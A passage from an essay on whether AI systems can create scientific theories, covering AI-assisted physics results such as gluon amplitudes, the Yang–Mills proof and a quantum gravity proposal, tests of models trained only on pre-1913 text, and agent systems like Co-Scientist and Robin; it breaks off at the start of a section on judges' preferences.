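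The argument works by counting vectors. An amplitude for n gluons contains n vectors that describe their spins and at most n − 2 that describe their momenta, and it multiplies these vectors together in pairs. Physicists can choose a description in which all the spin vectors are perpendicular to each other, so the product of any two is zero. To avoid a zero, every spin vector would have to be paired with a momentum, but there aren't enough momenta, so the amplitude is zero.

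Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues point out in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) that this choice of description is impossible when the momenta line up in a special way. The alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no collider could produce it. Physicists study such cases because they can reveal the structure of a theory.

The work went as follows, by OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) and the paper itself:

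1. The physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. The expression for six had 32 terms.
2. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for the case in which one incoming minus gluon decays into plus gluons. It saw a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.
3. An internal OpenAI model spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it.
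4. The physicists checked the formula by hand against a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones. They also confirmed that it behaves correctly as one gluon's energy falls to zero.

Apart from some standard factors, the formula is:

A = ½(s₂ + t₂) × ½(s₃ + t₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)

Every s and t is either +1 or −1. The sign sₘ depends on the momenta of gluons m and m + 1, and tₘ depends on the momentum of gluon 1 and the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. If the two signs in a factor are equal, the factor is +1 or −1. If they differ, the factor is 0, which makes the whole amplitude zero. For six gluons, four short factors replace the 32 terms.

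BACON likewise found a pattern in cases that other people had prepared, in its case data on Kepler's planets. The proof covers every number of gluons, whereas four cases alone would have been weak support for the formula. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, told OpenAI that he had long thought computers might find such simple formulas. He values them because they often lead physicists to deeper structures that explain the simplicity. The paper leaves that explanation to later work.

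The physicist Andrew Strominger, one of the paper's authors, chose a problem that his group had failed to solve but understood well enough to pose clearly, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). The group's calculations by hand had also shown the surprising part, that the amplitudes are not zero. Strominger said that at one moment he felt he was working with a creative person, but added that this was "all psychological".

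### Proving that a known theory is consistent

The existence proof that OpenAI announced on 26 October covers several quantum field theories. The most important is Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations physicists use to describe the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces. Physicists use approximations to get predictions from the theory, and experiments confirm these predictions very accurately, but nobody had shown that the exact equations make sense.

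Mathematicians can construct such a theory by first replacing continuous spacetime with a grid of points in a box, where every calculation is finite. They then have to show that the results approach definite limits as the grid spacing shrinks to zero and the box grows without limit, and that these limits satisfy a list of axioms. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check a construction of the simplest kind of theory, in which particles never interact, but theories with interacting particles are far harder to construct.

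OpenAI's model produced its Yang–Mills proof on 9 September and OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to the announcement that the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit quotes in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. Five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, then checked whether the roughly one million lines of Lean matched the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page ordinary-language version.

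Woit is much less impressed. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he rejects supporters' view that the proof settles half of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't settle what the formal statement should say. For example, a commenter on his blog notes that a theory could satisfy the axioms and later turn out to have particles that don't interact. Woit also objects that OpenAI described a related result as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", although it has no Higgs field. He is clearly right, because the Higgs field is part of the Standard Model and gives many of its particles their mass.

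Even on the most generous view, the proof is not a new theory of nature, because proving that the equations Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published in 1954 are consistent adds no new predictions. Newton's followers used calculus to predict the planets' positions for well over a century before mathematicians made calculus rigorous, and doing so did not change the predictions. Edward Witten, who helped write the official prize problem, calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. It builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thinks ten people like him could have completed it by the 1990s. The other half of the prize problem is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. A proof of that might help explain why quarks bind together, but Witten guesses that such a proof is far off.

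### A proposed quantum theory of gravity

On 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who is affiliated with Stanford and works for OpenAI, posted the closest thing yet to a new physical theory written with AI. Einstein's general relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, and physicists have no agreed way to combine it with quantum mechanics. The usual approach treats gravity as small ripples, called gravitons, on a fixed background, but this leads to infinite answers that the standard techniques cannot remove.

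Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, avoids choosing a background. His construction has four main steps:

1. Take a region of spacetime bounded by two cones of light rays, one spreading out from an earlier event and the other closing in on a later one.
2. Solve some of Einstein's equations on the cones before bringing in quantum mechanics. This leaves a set of quantities that can vary freely.
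3. Apply the rules of quantum mechanics to those quantities.
4. Join neighbouring regions by adding up the contributions of every possible state on the boundary they share.

Chandrasekaran reports that each of these sums is finite. One of them describes a pair of gravitons appearing and disappearing, and it becomes infinite if it is first expanded in powers of G, the strength of gravity. An invented example shows how this can happen. The area under the curve 1/(x(1 + Gx)) from x = 1 onwards is ln(1 + 1/G), or about 4.6 when G is 0.01. If the curve is expanded in powers of G, the first term is 1/x, and the area under 1/x is infinite. The infinity comes from expanding the curve before calculating the area, and Chandrasekaran claims that something similar is true of gravity.

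His construction also recovers known results. At low energies, it gives Einstein's equations with the first quantum corrections. It gives the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, including a small correction that the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method.

Chandrasekaran is the sole author. He writes that he developed several of the calculations and proofs in "detailed, back and forth collaboration" with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). He does not specify which calculations and proofs these were. In October he had described using AI agents on a different paper. He chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged whether the results mattered, while the agents did calculations, tried alternatives and reviewed arguments, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra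 para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

Other physicists reacted sceptically, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. Jonathan Oppenheim thinks the paper does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He also had Claude review it, and Claude found more than ten faults. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer complains that the paper contains no testable hypotheses and overlaps with earlier work. Nirmalya Kajuri is impressed by the amount of material, which he thinks would have taken years to produce before AI.

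Woit dismissed the paper as "worthless slop" in the comments on his blog, because he has seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity and none has worked out. This is a sensible way to decide what to read, but it is weak evidence about this particular paper, and one of his readers replied that its main ideas are clearly explained. Woit's better point is that mathematicians know a paper contains something of value if Lean has verified its AI-written proof of something important, whereas a proposed physical theory comes with no such guarantee.

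*ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarises the most specific criticism, which comes from an unnamed critic. In general relativity, physical laws don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The critic says that Chandrasekaran assumes his quantum theory has this symmetry and doesn't prove that any consistent theory meets all his conditions. If this is right, Chandrasekaran lacks an existence proof like the one OpenAI's model produced for Yang–Mills theory. His claim that a region of limited size has only finitely many independent states would also be in doubt, because he derives it from the symmetry.

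If the gap can be filled, the work might count as a new framework in physics to which AI contributed, a category that Shalyt's team left empty. For now it is a proposal with specific, unanswered objections, and a physicist supplied at least part of it.

### Choosing questions

Chandra and colleagues think agents are not yet good at deciding what to work on. Physicists have to construct theories, ask questions about them and turn those questions into calculations before they have a problem like the ones in the test. When the researchers asked agents for new problems, the agents focused on details that a person might find uninteresting. Agents were also poor at looking for an easier problem that is still worth solving, which good physicists do when they get stuck.

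People can do these things, so they are physically possible, and there is little evidence that AI can't do them. The researchers admit that they are reporting impressions they cannot quantify. Strominger and Chandrasekaran chose their questions themselves, as did Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist visiting OpenAI. In October, Craig published a way to put certain particles on a grid, which physicists had struggled to do for decades. According to *AI and Chiral Fermions*, he proposed the strategy and Astra led the proof. None of these projects tested whether a model could find a good question itself.

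The Yale group's experience is more informative because its agents failed even on questions that physicists already considered important, so choosing the topic can't be the only difficulty. Turning an open question into a calculation takes many smaller decisions, such as which approximation to make and when to give up on an approach. Physicists may learn only much later whether a decision was good, so a model has little feedback to learn from.

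### Testing theories against nature

*AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a physicist's article in Science 2.0, argues that a mathematical proof settles a question whatever the universe is like, but a consistent physical theory may describe a universe other than ours. According to the article, neither AI nor a human theorist can find out by calculation alone whether a theory describes our universe.

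The writer uses the example of general relativity, which accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century that astronomers had known about for decades. This was good evidence for the theory because it needed no adjustment to match the drift. But the theory also predicted that the sun would bend starlight by twice as much as a Newtonian calculation suggests, and astronomers confirmed this during an eclipse in 1919. Chandrasekaran's work so far is closer to the Mercury calculation, but he has shown agreement with another calculation rather than a measurement, since nobody has ever measured the entropy of a black hole.

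Human theorists are also limited by the need for experiments. Physicists expect the quantum effects of gravity to become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. People developed string theory and loop quantum gravity decades ago, but no experiment has shown whether either is right. No person has produced a confirmed theory of quantum gravity, so it would be unfair to conclude that an AI system can't create theories because it hasn't produced one either.

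This limit nevertheless makes it harder to build an AI system that is good at creating theories. AlphaZero could learn from the result of every game, but a system that proposes theories of gravity can check only that they are consistent and agree with what physicists already know, and many wrong theories would pass both checks. The problem is less severe where measurements already exist or new ones are easy to make. For example, astronomers have decades of data on dark matter, so they could start testing a new theory of it immediately.

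## The Einstein test: models trained only on old texts

Physicists can check a machine's rediscovery of an old theory without waiting for an experiment, because they already know the theory works. In February 2026, in a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, Demis Hassabis suggested training an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he considers this a true test of full artificial general intelligence, which he defines as having all the cognitive capabilities of humans. He thought that existing systems couldn't pass and that one that could was still a few years away. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses another version, with a 1901 cutoff and special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion, as the target.

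### What a fair test would require

Hassabis described the test in a sentence or two, and a fair version needs more rules. It could work like this:

1. The builders hand over the system's design and training procedure before they know which discovery it will face.
2. Experts choose a historical breakthrough and collect everything people knew before it, and nothing later.
3. The examiners tell the system which problem to work on, without pointing to the clues that turned out to matter.
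4. The system can ask for experimental results, and the examiners supply any that scientists of the period could have obtained.
5. The system decides when it has finished. It passes if its theory is mathematically equivalent to the historical one or better.

The last rule stops a physicist who knows the answer from picking the best of ten thousand attempts. But special relativity shows that equivalent mathematics may not be enough. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Many physicists kept the ether anyway, according to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shorten as they move through it, which would cancel the expected signal. Their length would have to be multiplied by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the earth's speed, about 30 kilometres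 a second, and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. That is a reduction of five parts in a billion.

By 1904 Lorentz had essentially the same equations as Einstein, but he treated the altered time in them as a mathematical device. Einstein took it to be actual time, which meant that moving clocks really run slow. A system that repeated Lorentz's work would come very close to passing without making Einstein's main advance. The examiners would therefore have to judge the explanation as well as the equations, and no automatic checker can do that.

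### Why an ordinary model cannot take the test

Ordinary language models are unsuitable for the Einstein test because their training data contains thousands of explanations of relativity. Telling such a model to reason as though it were 1911 doesn't remove that knowledge. The cleanest solution is to train a model from scratch only on old text, which several small groups have tried.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens. Both groups found that information from after the cutoff date easily gets into such models. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie names Franklin Roosevelt and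 lists some of his New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany also got into the model.

One cause is that libraries often date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be catalogued as Victorian. Luo's team traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes with this error. This is a particular problem for the Einstein test because scientific journals run for a long time. *Nature*, for example, began in 1869.

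Transcription errors are another problem, because the old texts exist on paper and the programs that usually convert scans into text make many mistakes. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on such transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained with equal computation on human transcriptions. Newer programs built on language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

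Finally, a newly trained model only continues text, and developers have to teach it to answer questions. Levine's team used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias for this, but then had Claude judge Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version wrote in lists, like a modern website. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, in which Claude wrote some of the example questions but the answers could use only words from a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

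To measure leaks, Luo's team asked several models about historical events from before and after the models' cutoffs. In the figures below, an answer counts as correct if it adds true information about the event, even if it gets the year wrong.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Correct on earlier events | Correct on later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
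| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |

These leaks may be larger than they look, because a model with poor recall reveals little of what has leaked into its training data. GPT-1900 recalled few of the events it should have known about, so its low figure doesn't show that its data were clean. The questions were also about events in general, so the figures would barely change if the data included a single chapter explaining relativity, which could spoil the Einstein test.

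### GPT-1900's attempt at modern physics

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, built GPT-1900, also known as Machina Mirabilis, to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. He trained it in stages, which he lists in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* and the notes on his other versions:

1. The network learned from about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900.
2. It continued on physics texts.
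3. It learned to answer questions, from examples that modern language models had written.
4. It practised on experiments that contradict 19th-century physics, and received rewards for reasoning well about them.

One of these experiments showed the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets.

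Given this evidence, GPT-1900 once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, as 张 reports from a feature in *Nature*. Hla also gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall just as they do on earth. The model could then suggest that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. But it mostly failed, and tended to imitate the phrasing of old books without connecting the physical facts.

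Even the good answers are weak evidence that the model came up with new ideas. The elevator scenario contains most of the idea the model was supposed to find, and Hla's prompts also listed assumptions to doubt. Under the rules above, both would count as pointing to the clues that mattered. The answer about light may come from an old source, because in the 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as a series of independent pulses in the ether.

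Hla, writing as mhla in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, acknowledges that his standard model "includes some post-1900 data", and he trained a cleaner one. The physics texts for another version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, run up to 1905. By then Max Planck had proposed that matter emits and absorbs energy in fixed amounts. Hla also describes a filter that rejects any document containing words such as "photon" or "spacetime", but such a filter can't catch modern ideas expressed in older words.

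Modern physics could also have leaked in through the rewards, because a language model trained on modern texts judged the answers. If such a judge gives slightly higher marks to answers that resemble modern physics, training will push the model towards modern physics even if all its training texts are old.

### Why small models prove little

GPT-1900 would probably have failed even if language models were perfectly capable of inventing theories. On the harder half of a multiple-choice test of school science, Luo and colleagues found that the basic GPT-1900 scored 23.9 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Talkie scored 35.6 percent, and a modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 51.6 percent. (Part of the gap comes from the modern wording of such tests. When Luo's team rewrote a different test in the prose of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose and the modern models' scores fell.)

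The computation needed to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this estimate, GPT-3 needed about 700 times as much as the first stage of GPT-1900 and about 15 times as much as Talkie. Yet GPT-3, from 2020, could not solve Olympiad problems, let alone open ones. If someone had tested a model of GPT-1900's size on the unit-distance conjecture, we could have learned nothing from its failure about what larger models did in 2026.

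Talkie did write some correct programs in Python, a programming language that appeared about 60 years after its training cutoff, when Levine and colleagues gave it examples. When it was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples. But larger models trained on old text did better than smaller ones.

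The supply of old text may limit how capable these models can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far less capable than the systems that proved theorems in 2026, which also had extensive training in reasoning. Some of that training might be possible without revealing later discoveries, since a program that checks proofs contains no physics, but the problems would have to come from the same period as the text.

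Researchers are also looking for tests that ordinary models can take. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary, though a strong model may still recognize them. The British research agency ARIA (2026) instead had an AI system investigate simple virtual worlds whose laws, like those in *NewtonBench*, differ from ours. But a person has to invent those laws, and is unlikely to invent anything as deep as relativity.

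### Zahavy's argument about the missing leap

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that bigger models of the same kind would fail as well. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind and was involved in AlphaProof. He distinguishes three kinds of inference, which the history of astronomy illustrates:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Newton's law and the positions of the known planets give the path that Uranus should follow.
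- Induction finds a rule in many cases, as BACON did with Kepler's third law.
- Abduction starts from a surprising result and infers something that would explain it. Uranus strayed from its predicted path, so Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune.

Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit. Le Verrier inferred another unknown planet, which people called Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. This time Newton's law of gravity was wrong, and Einstein had to replace it.

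Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but that neither could have led to general relativity. Induction needs errors to learn from, and Newton's theory made almost none. Its error for Mercury was about one part in 12 million of a full circle for each orbit, so a program trained to reduce its errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Deduction needs premises that it can't supply itself.

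Some AI researchers think of discovery as compression, or finding the shortest description of the data. The total to minimise is:

length of the theory + length of the corrections the data still need

Adding Vulcan to Newton's theory takes only a few numbers, for the planet's mass and orbit, while general relativity requires a new geometry. Zahavy concludes that a program seeking the shortest description might well have chosen Vulcan. That seems right if the data consist only of planetary positions. But a description of all the physics known after 1905 would also have to deal with the conflict between special relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light, and Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance.

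This conflict was a sign that something was wrong, even though it wasn't an error in a prediction. Zahavy agrees that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly find one of this kind, much as it finds a bug in a program. He also concedes that a modern model given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity.

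That leaves the choice of premises. The most important was the equivalence principle, that nobody inside a small closed box can tell gravity from acceleration. Einstein had and published this idea in 1907 and developed it in a 1911 paper, so a complete library of physics up to 1911 would contain it. The system in Hassabis's test would still have to see, as Einstein did in 1912, that it needed the mathematics of curvature, but it would not have to make the leap that Zahavy considers most characteristic of invention. A 1906 cutoff would test that leap much better.

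### Can language models make such leaps?

Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap is too strong. Finding the cause of an unexpected bug is abduction, and language models do it every day. Zahavy himself gives Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles as an example of abductive reasoning, because a solver sees too few examples for statistics to help. Language models have since solved nearly all of the first set of these puzzles.

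He would probably reply that these puzzles leave out what mattered most, which was Einstein's use of imagined physical experience. Einstein pictured what a physicist in the elevator would feel and recognised it as the feeling of weight. A language model has only words, and Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking.

This is good evidence about Einstein, but like Eliot Hearst's argument about chess, it doesn't establish that a machine must work the way a person does. Einstein had never been in an accelerating box in empty space either. He combined ordinary experiences of falling and of being pressed against a floor, which people have often described in words. Whether such descriptions are enough is an open question, and Zahavy offers no experiment that would answer it. He also limits his claim about physical simulation to the physical sciences.

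His remedy is to give AI systems world models, which are simulations they can act in. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* contrasts these with video generators. A video generator shows an apple falling because that is what usually comes next, whereas an agent in a world model can cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. This would help a system notice that everything in a falling elevator floats. But physicists had long known that all objects fall at the same rate, and Newton had tested this with pendulums. Einstein's contribution was to treat the coincidence as a basic principle.

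A scientist needs a reason to spend years working on such a coincidence. The Ruffian, a newsletter that discusses Zahavy's paper, suggests that great scientists often have deep convictions that guide their search. Michael Faraday, for example, believed that God had made nature orderly, so forces that seemed separate should turn out to be connected. A developer could give an AI system a conviction like this in one sentence. But convictions also mislead people. Kepler's belief in cosmic geometry led him to try to fit the planets' orbits around the five regular solids. Shalyt and colleagues stress the related ability to stick with a risky hypothesis long enough to test it. Einstein needed eight years to get from his happiest thought to the final equations.

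### Explanation as the mark of general intelligence

The physicist David Deutsch also thinks that prediction and pattern-finding are not enough, but for a different reason. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in arguing that scientists guess at explanations and then criticise them, rather than deriving theories from data by induction. For Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. The Greek myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter grieves for her daughter is a bad explanation, because a different god with a different sorrow would account for winter equally well. The tilt of the earth's axis is a good one because it also implies that the southern hemisphere has summer while the north has winter, and nobody could drop that detail without giving up the explanation.

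Deutsch thinks people are generally intelligent because they can create new explanations, and that getting better at chess brings a program no closer to that ability. Herbert Simon saw discovery as ordinary problem solving, so he would have denied that creating explanations takes a special ability.

One advantage of Deutsch's criterion over the Einstein test is that ordinary people meet it. Someone who works out why the kitchen light keeps failing has created a small explanation. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra's written rules for unfamiliar games look like a first step towards creating explanations. Deutsch's supporters could object that Astra only combined ideas from its training data, but, as with the unit-distance disproof, there is no agreed way to tell a new idea from a new combination of old ones.

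### What a pass or a failure would mean

Almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed to discover general relativity, although the mathematician David Hilbert was close behind Einstein by the end. Most scientists today would fail too. The AI researcher Thomas Wolf plainly had general intelligence as a doctoral student, but he writes that, after always being an excellent student, he was shocked to find he could hardly invent anything that wasn't already in a book.

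A pass would therefore be much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose a system with general intelligence would pass one time in ten, and a system without it one time in a thousand. A pass would multiply the odds that the system has general intelligence by 100. A failure would hardly change those odds, multiplying them by 0.9/0.999, or about 0.9.

If a language model trained only on text from before 1907 passed the test under fair rules, that would refute Zahavy's claim. The result would be less impressive if the builders had designed the system around the answer. In the orbit experiments, for example, the researchers let a network see exactly two past positions because Newton's equations require two. Passing the test on several discoveries that the builders couldn't anticipate would address both this concern and the possibility of a lucky guess.

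A failure would be more informative if the system matched the best models of 2026 at mathematics. It could read every physics paper of the period and work for the equivalent of thousands of years. If it still kept using the ether or Vulcan in its explanations, the likely reason would be a specific weakness in questioning premises rather than a general lack of ability.

Examiners could also run the test with a problem that nobody has solved. The strongest existing models could then take part, because their training data couldn't contain the answer, but the examiners would have no known answer to mark against.

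## AI systems that propose hypotheses and test them

The Einstein test requires a single system to produce a whole theory. But most science is teamwork, and a group of systems might be able to produce a theory even if none of them could alone. One could search the literature, another could propose hypotheses, and others could design experiments and analyse the results.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler took this idea much further. He argued that advanced AI need not be a single mind with goals of its own. He described a growing collection of services, each of which performs some task, such as translating a text. One of these services would develop new ones, so when a task came up that no existing service could do, the collection could produce one that did. The whole would then have a flexible, general intelligence even if most of its parts were narrow.

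On this view, a chess program could be one part of a general system without being an early stage of one. But in Drexler's scheme, the system's generality comes mainly from the service that develops new services. That service would have to handle tasks nobody had prepared it for, which is most of what Chollet means by intelligence.

In a small enough field, a narrow system can carry out the whole cycle of research. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that he and his colleagues built in the 2000s to find out what yeast genes do. Adam represented competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots, and then revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. But Adam could consider only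 hypotheses that its logical notation could express, so it could not have investigated what causes cholera. King thinks machines can now do each of the separate jobs in science, and that the remaining problem is to integrate them.

### Errors in a long chain of tasks

Integration is hard partly because errors accumulate. If a project has 20 steps and each independently has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

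The usual reply is that a system can check each step and try again if it went wrong. How much this helps depends on the checker:

| Checking | Chance that a step ends well | Chance that all 20 do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Catches half of all errors, one retry | 97.4% | 59% |
| Catches every error, one retry | 99.75% | 95% |

These figures assume that the checker never rejects good work and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The second assumption is optimistic for language models, because a model that misunderstands a step once may do so again.

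In mathematics, the proof checker Lean almost always catches invalid steps, so a proof can run to millions of lines. In biology, the decisive check is an experiment, which may take weeks. Builders of AI systems for biology therefore use language models to check the earlier steps, and test only the best candidates in the laboratory.

### How Co-Scientist works

Google's Co-Scientist is one of these systems. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe it as a team of agents, all of which run on the language model Gemini 2.0 but have different instructions. They work roughly as follows:

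1. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints.
2. The generation agent searches for relevant papers, simulates debates between experts and proposes hypotheses.
3. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. It discards the obviously flawed ones, then searches the literature to see whether the rest are new and plausible. In its most thorough review it breaks a hypothesis down into assumptions and checks each one separately.
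4. The ranking agent holds a tournament. It compares hypotheses in pairs, stages a debate about the leading ones, and picks a winner each time.
5. The evolution agent combines, simplifies or repairs the best hypotheses, and the results enter the tournament.
6. The meta-review agent looks for faults that keep coming up and adds advice to the other agents' instructions, and the cycle continues.
7. Human experts decide which of the top hypotheses to test.

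The tournament uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and every new hypothesis starts at 1,200. In the standard Elo system, the winner gains a fixed number multiplied by (1 − its expected score). If that number is 32, a new hypothesis gains 16 points for beating another new one and about 24 for beating one rated 1,400.

The reviews let the system check its hypotheses and try again. If a false assumption isn't essential to a hypothesis, the evolution agent can fix it later. Gottweis and colleagues found that the reflection agent needed to search the literature, because otherwise the system produced hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible.

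The ranking is the weak point because Gemini picks the winners in this tournament, whereas the rules of chess determine who has won a game. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as Co-Scientist used more computation, but this shows only that Gemini rated the later ones higher. In a small test of human opinion, experts ranked proposals from Co-Scientist and three language models on 11 problems, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so the experts' preference was very slight.

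Co-Scientist also differs from Drexler's collection of mostly narrow services, because a general language model does all of its narrow jobs. Its success would be evidence that a general model can benefit from a division of labour, but it would be only weak evidence on whether narrow systems can be combined into a general one.

### Results in the laboratory

The main laboratory test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for new uses, and oncologists chose five from its 30 top-ranked candidates. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. One of them, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with leukaemia patients who had received many other treatments.

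In a harder version of the test, Co-Scientist had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against this cancer. Experts again picked three to test, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. A concentration of 10 nanomolar halved the survival of one line of leukaemia cells, while halving the survival of non-cancerous control cells took 180 nanomolar. That gap is encouraging, because a treatment has to harm the cancer at doses that healthy cells can tolerate. But two of the other three leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was more toxic to the control cells than to those two lines.

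Researchers had previously tried to target the same protein in this cancer, though not with KIRA6, and Co-Scientist rated the idea as moderately novel. People set the goal, chose the final candidates and ran the experiments. To measure Co-Scientist's contribution, one would want to know how often drugs the oncologists chose on their own would have worked. Gottweis and colleagues stress that a drug that works in a dish may not work in patients.

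In another test, Co-Scientist came closer to inventing an explanation. Some pieces of DNA that carry genes for antibiotic resistance turn up in many species of bacteria, and a group of microbiologists had worked out why but not yet published the answer. They gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the DNA spreads by using the tails of different viruses that infect bacteria. This matched the microbiologists' finding.

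This was abduction, and the answer was a causal mechanism that experiments supported. It is a small-scale version of the Einstein test, with the advantage that an ordinary language model could take it. But the microbiologists had already done much of the work by finding a question with a neat answer.

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, went further by using results to choose its next hypothesis. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes its search for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. One agent read the literature and suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear debris. Another agent evaluated possible drugs, and people tested ten of them. A third agent analysed the data and found that one worked.

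Robin then proposed an experiment to find out why, which showed that the drug increased the cells' production of a protein that pumps out fats. Robin also used the first round of results to suggest a second set of drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors already prescribe for glaucoma, another eye disease. Rodriques and colleagues say that Robin came up with all the hypotheses, chose all the experiments and did all the data analysis, while people did the physical work. In the later *Nature* version of the study, Robin also suggested a mechanism involving the cells' daily rhythm that the team believes nobody had proposed before.

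Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) notes that both teams intend their systems to work with scientists, and that the treatments still need clinical trials. It also reports that Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Those models and Gemini 2.0 are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what such systems could do with current models.

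### Do the theories that judges prefer predict better?

Co-Scientist's tournament is useful only if the hypotheses that win debates tend to be true. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, September 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. The study compared 25 language models with 73 social scientists (13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students).

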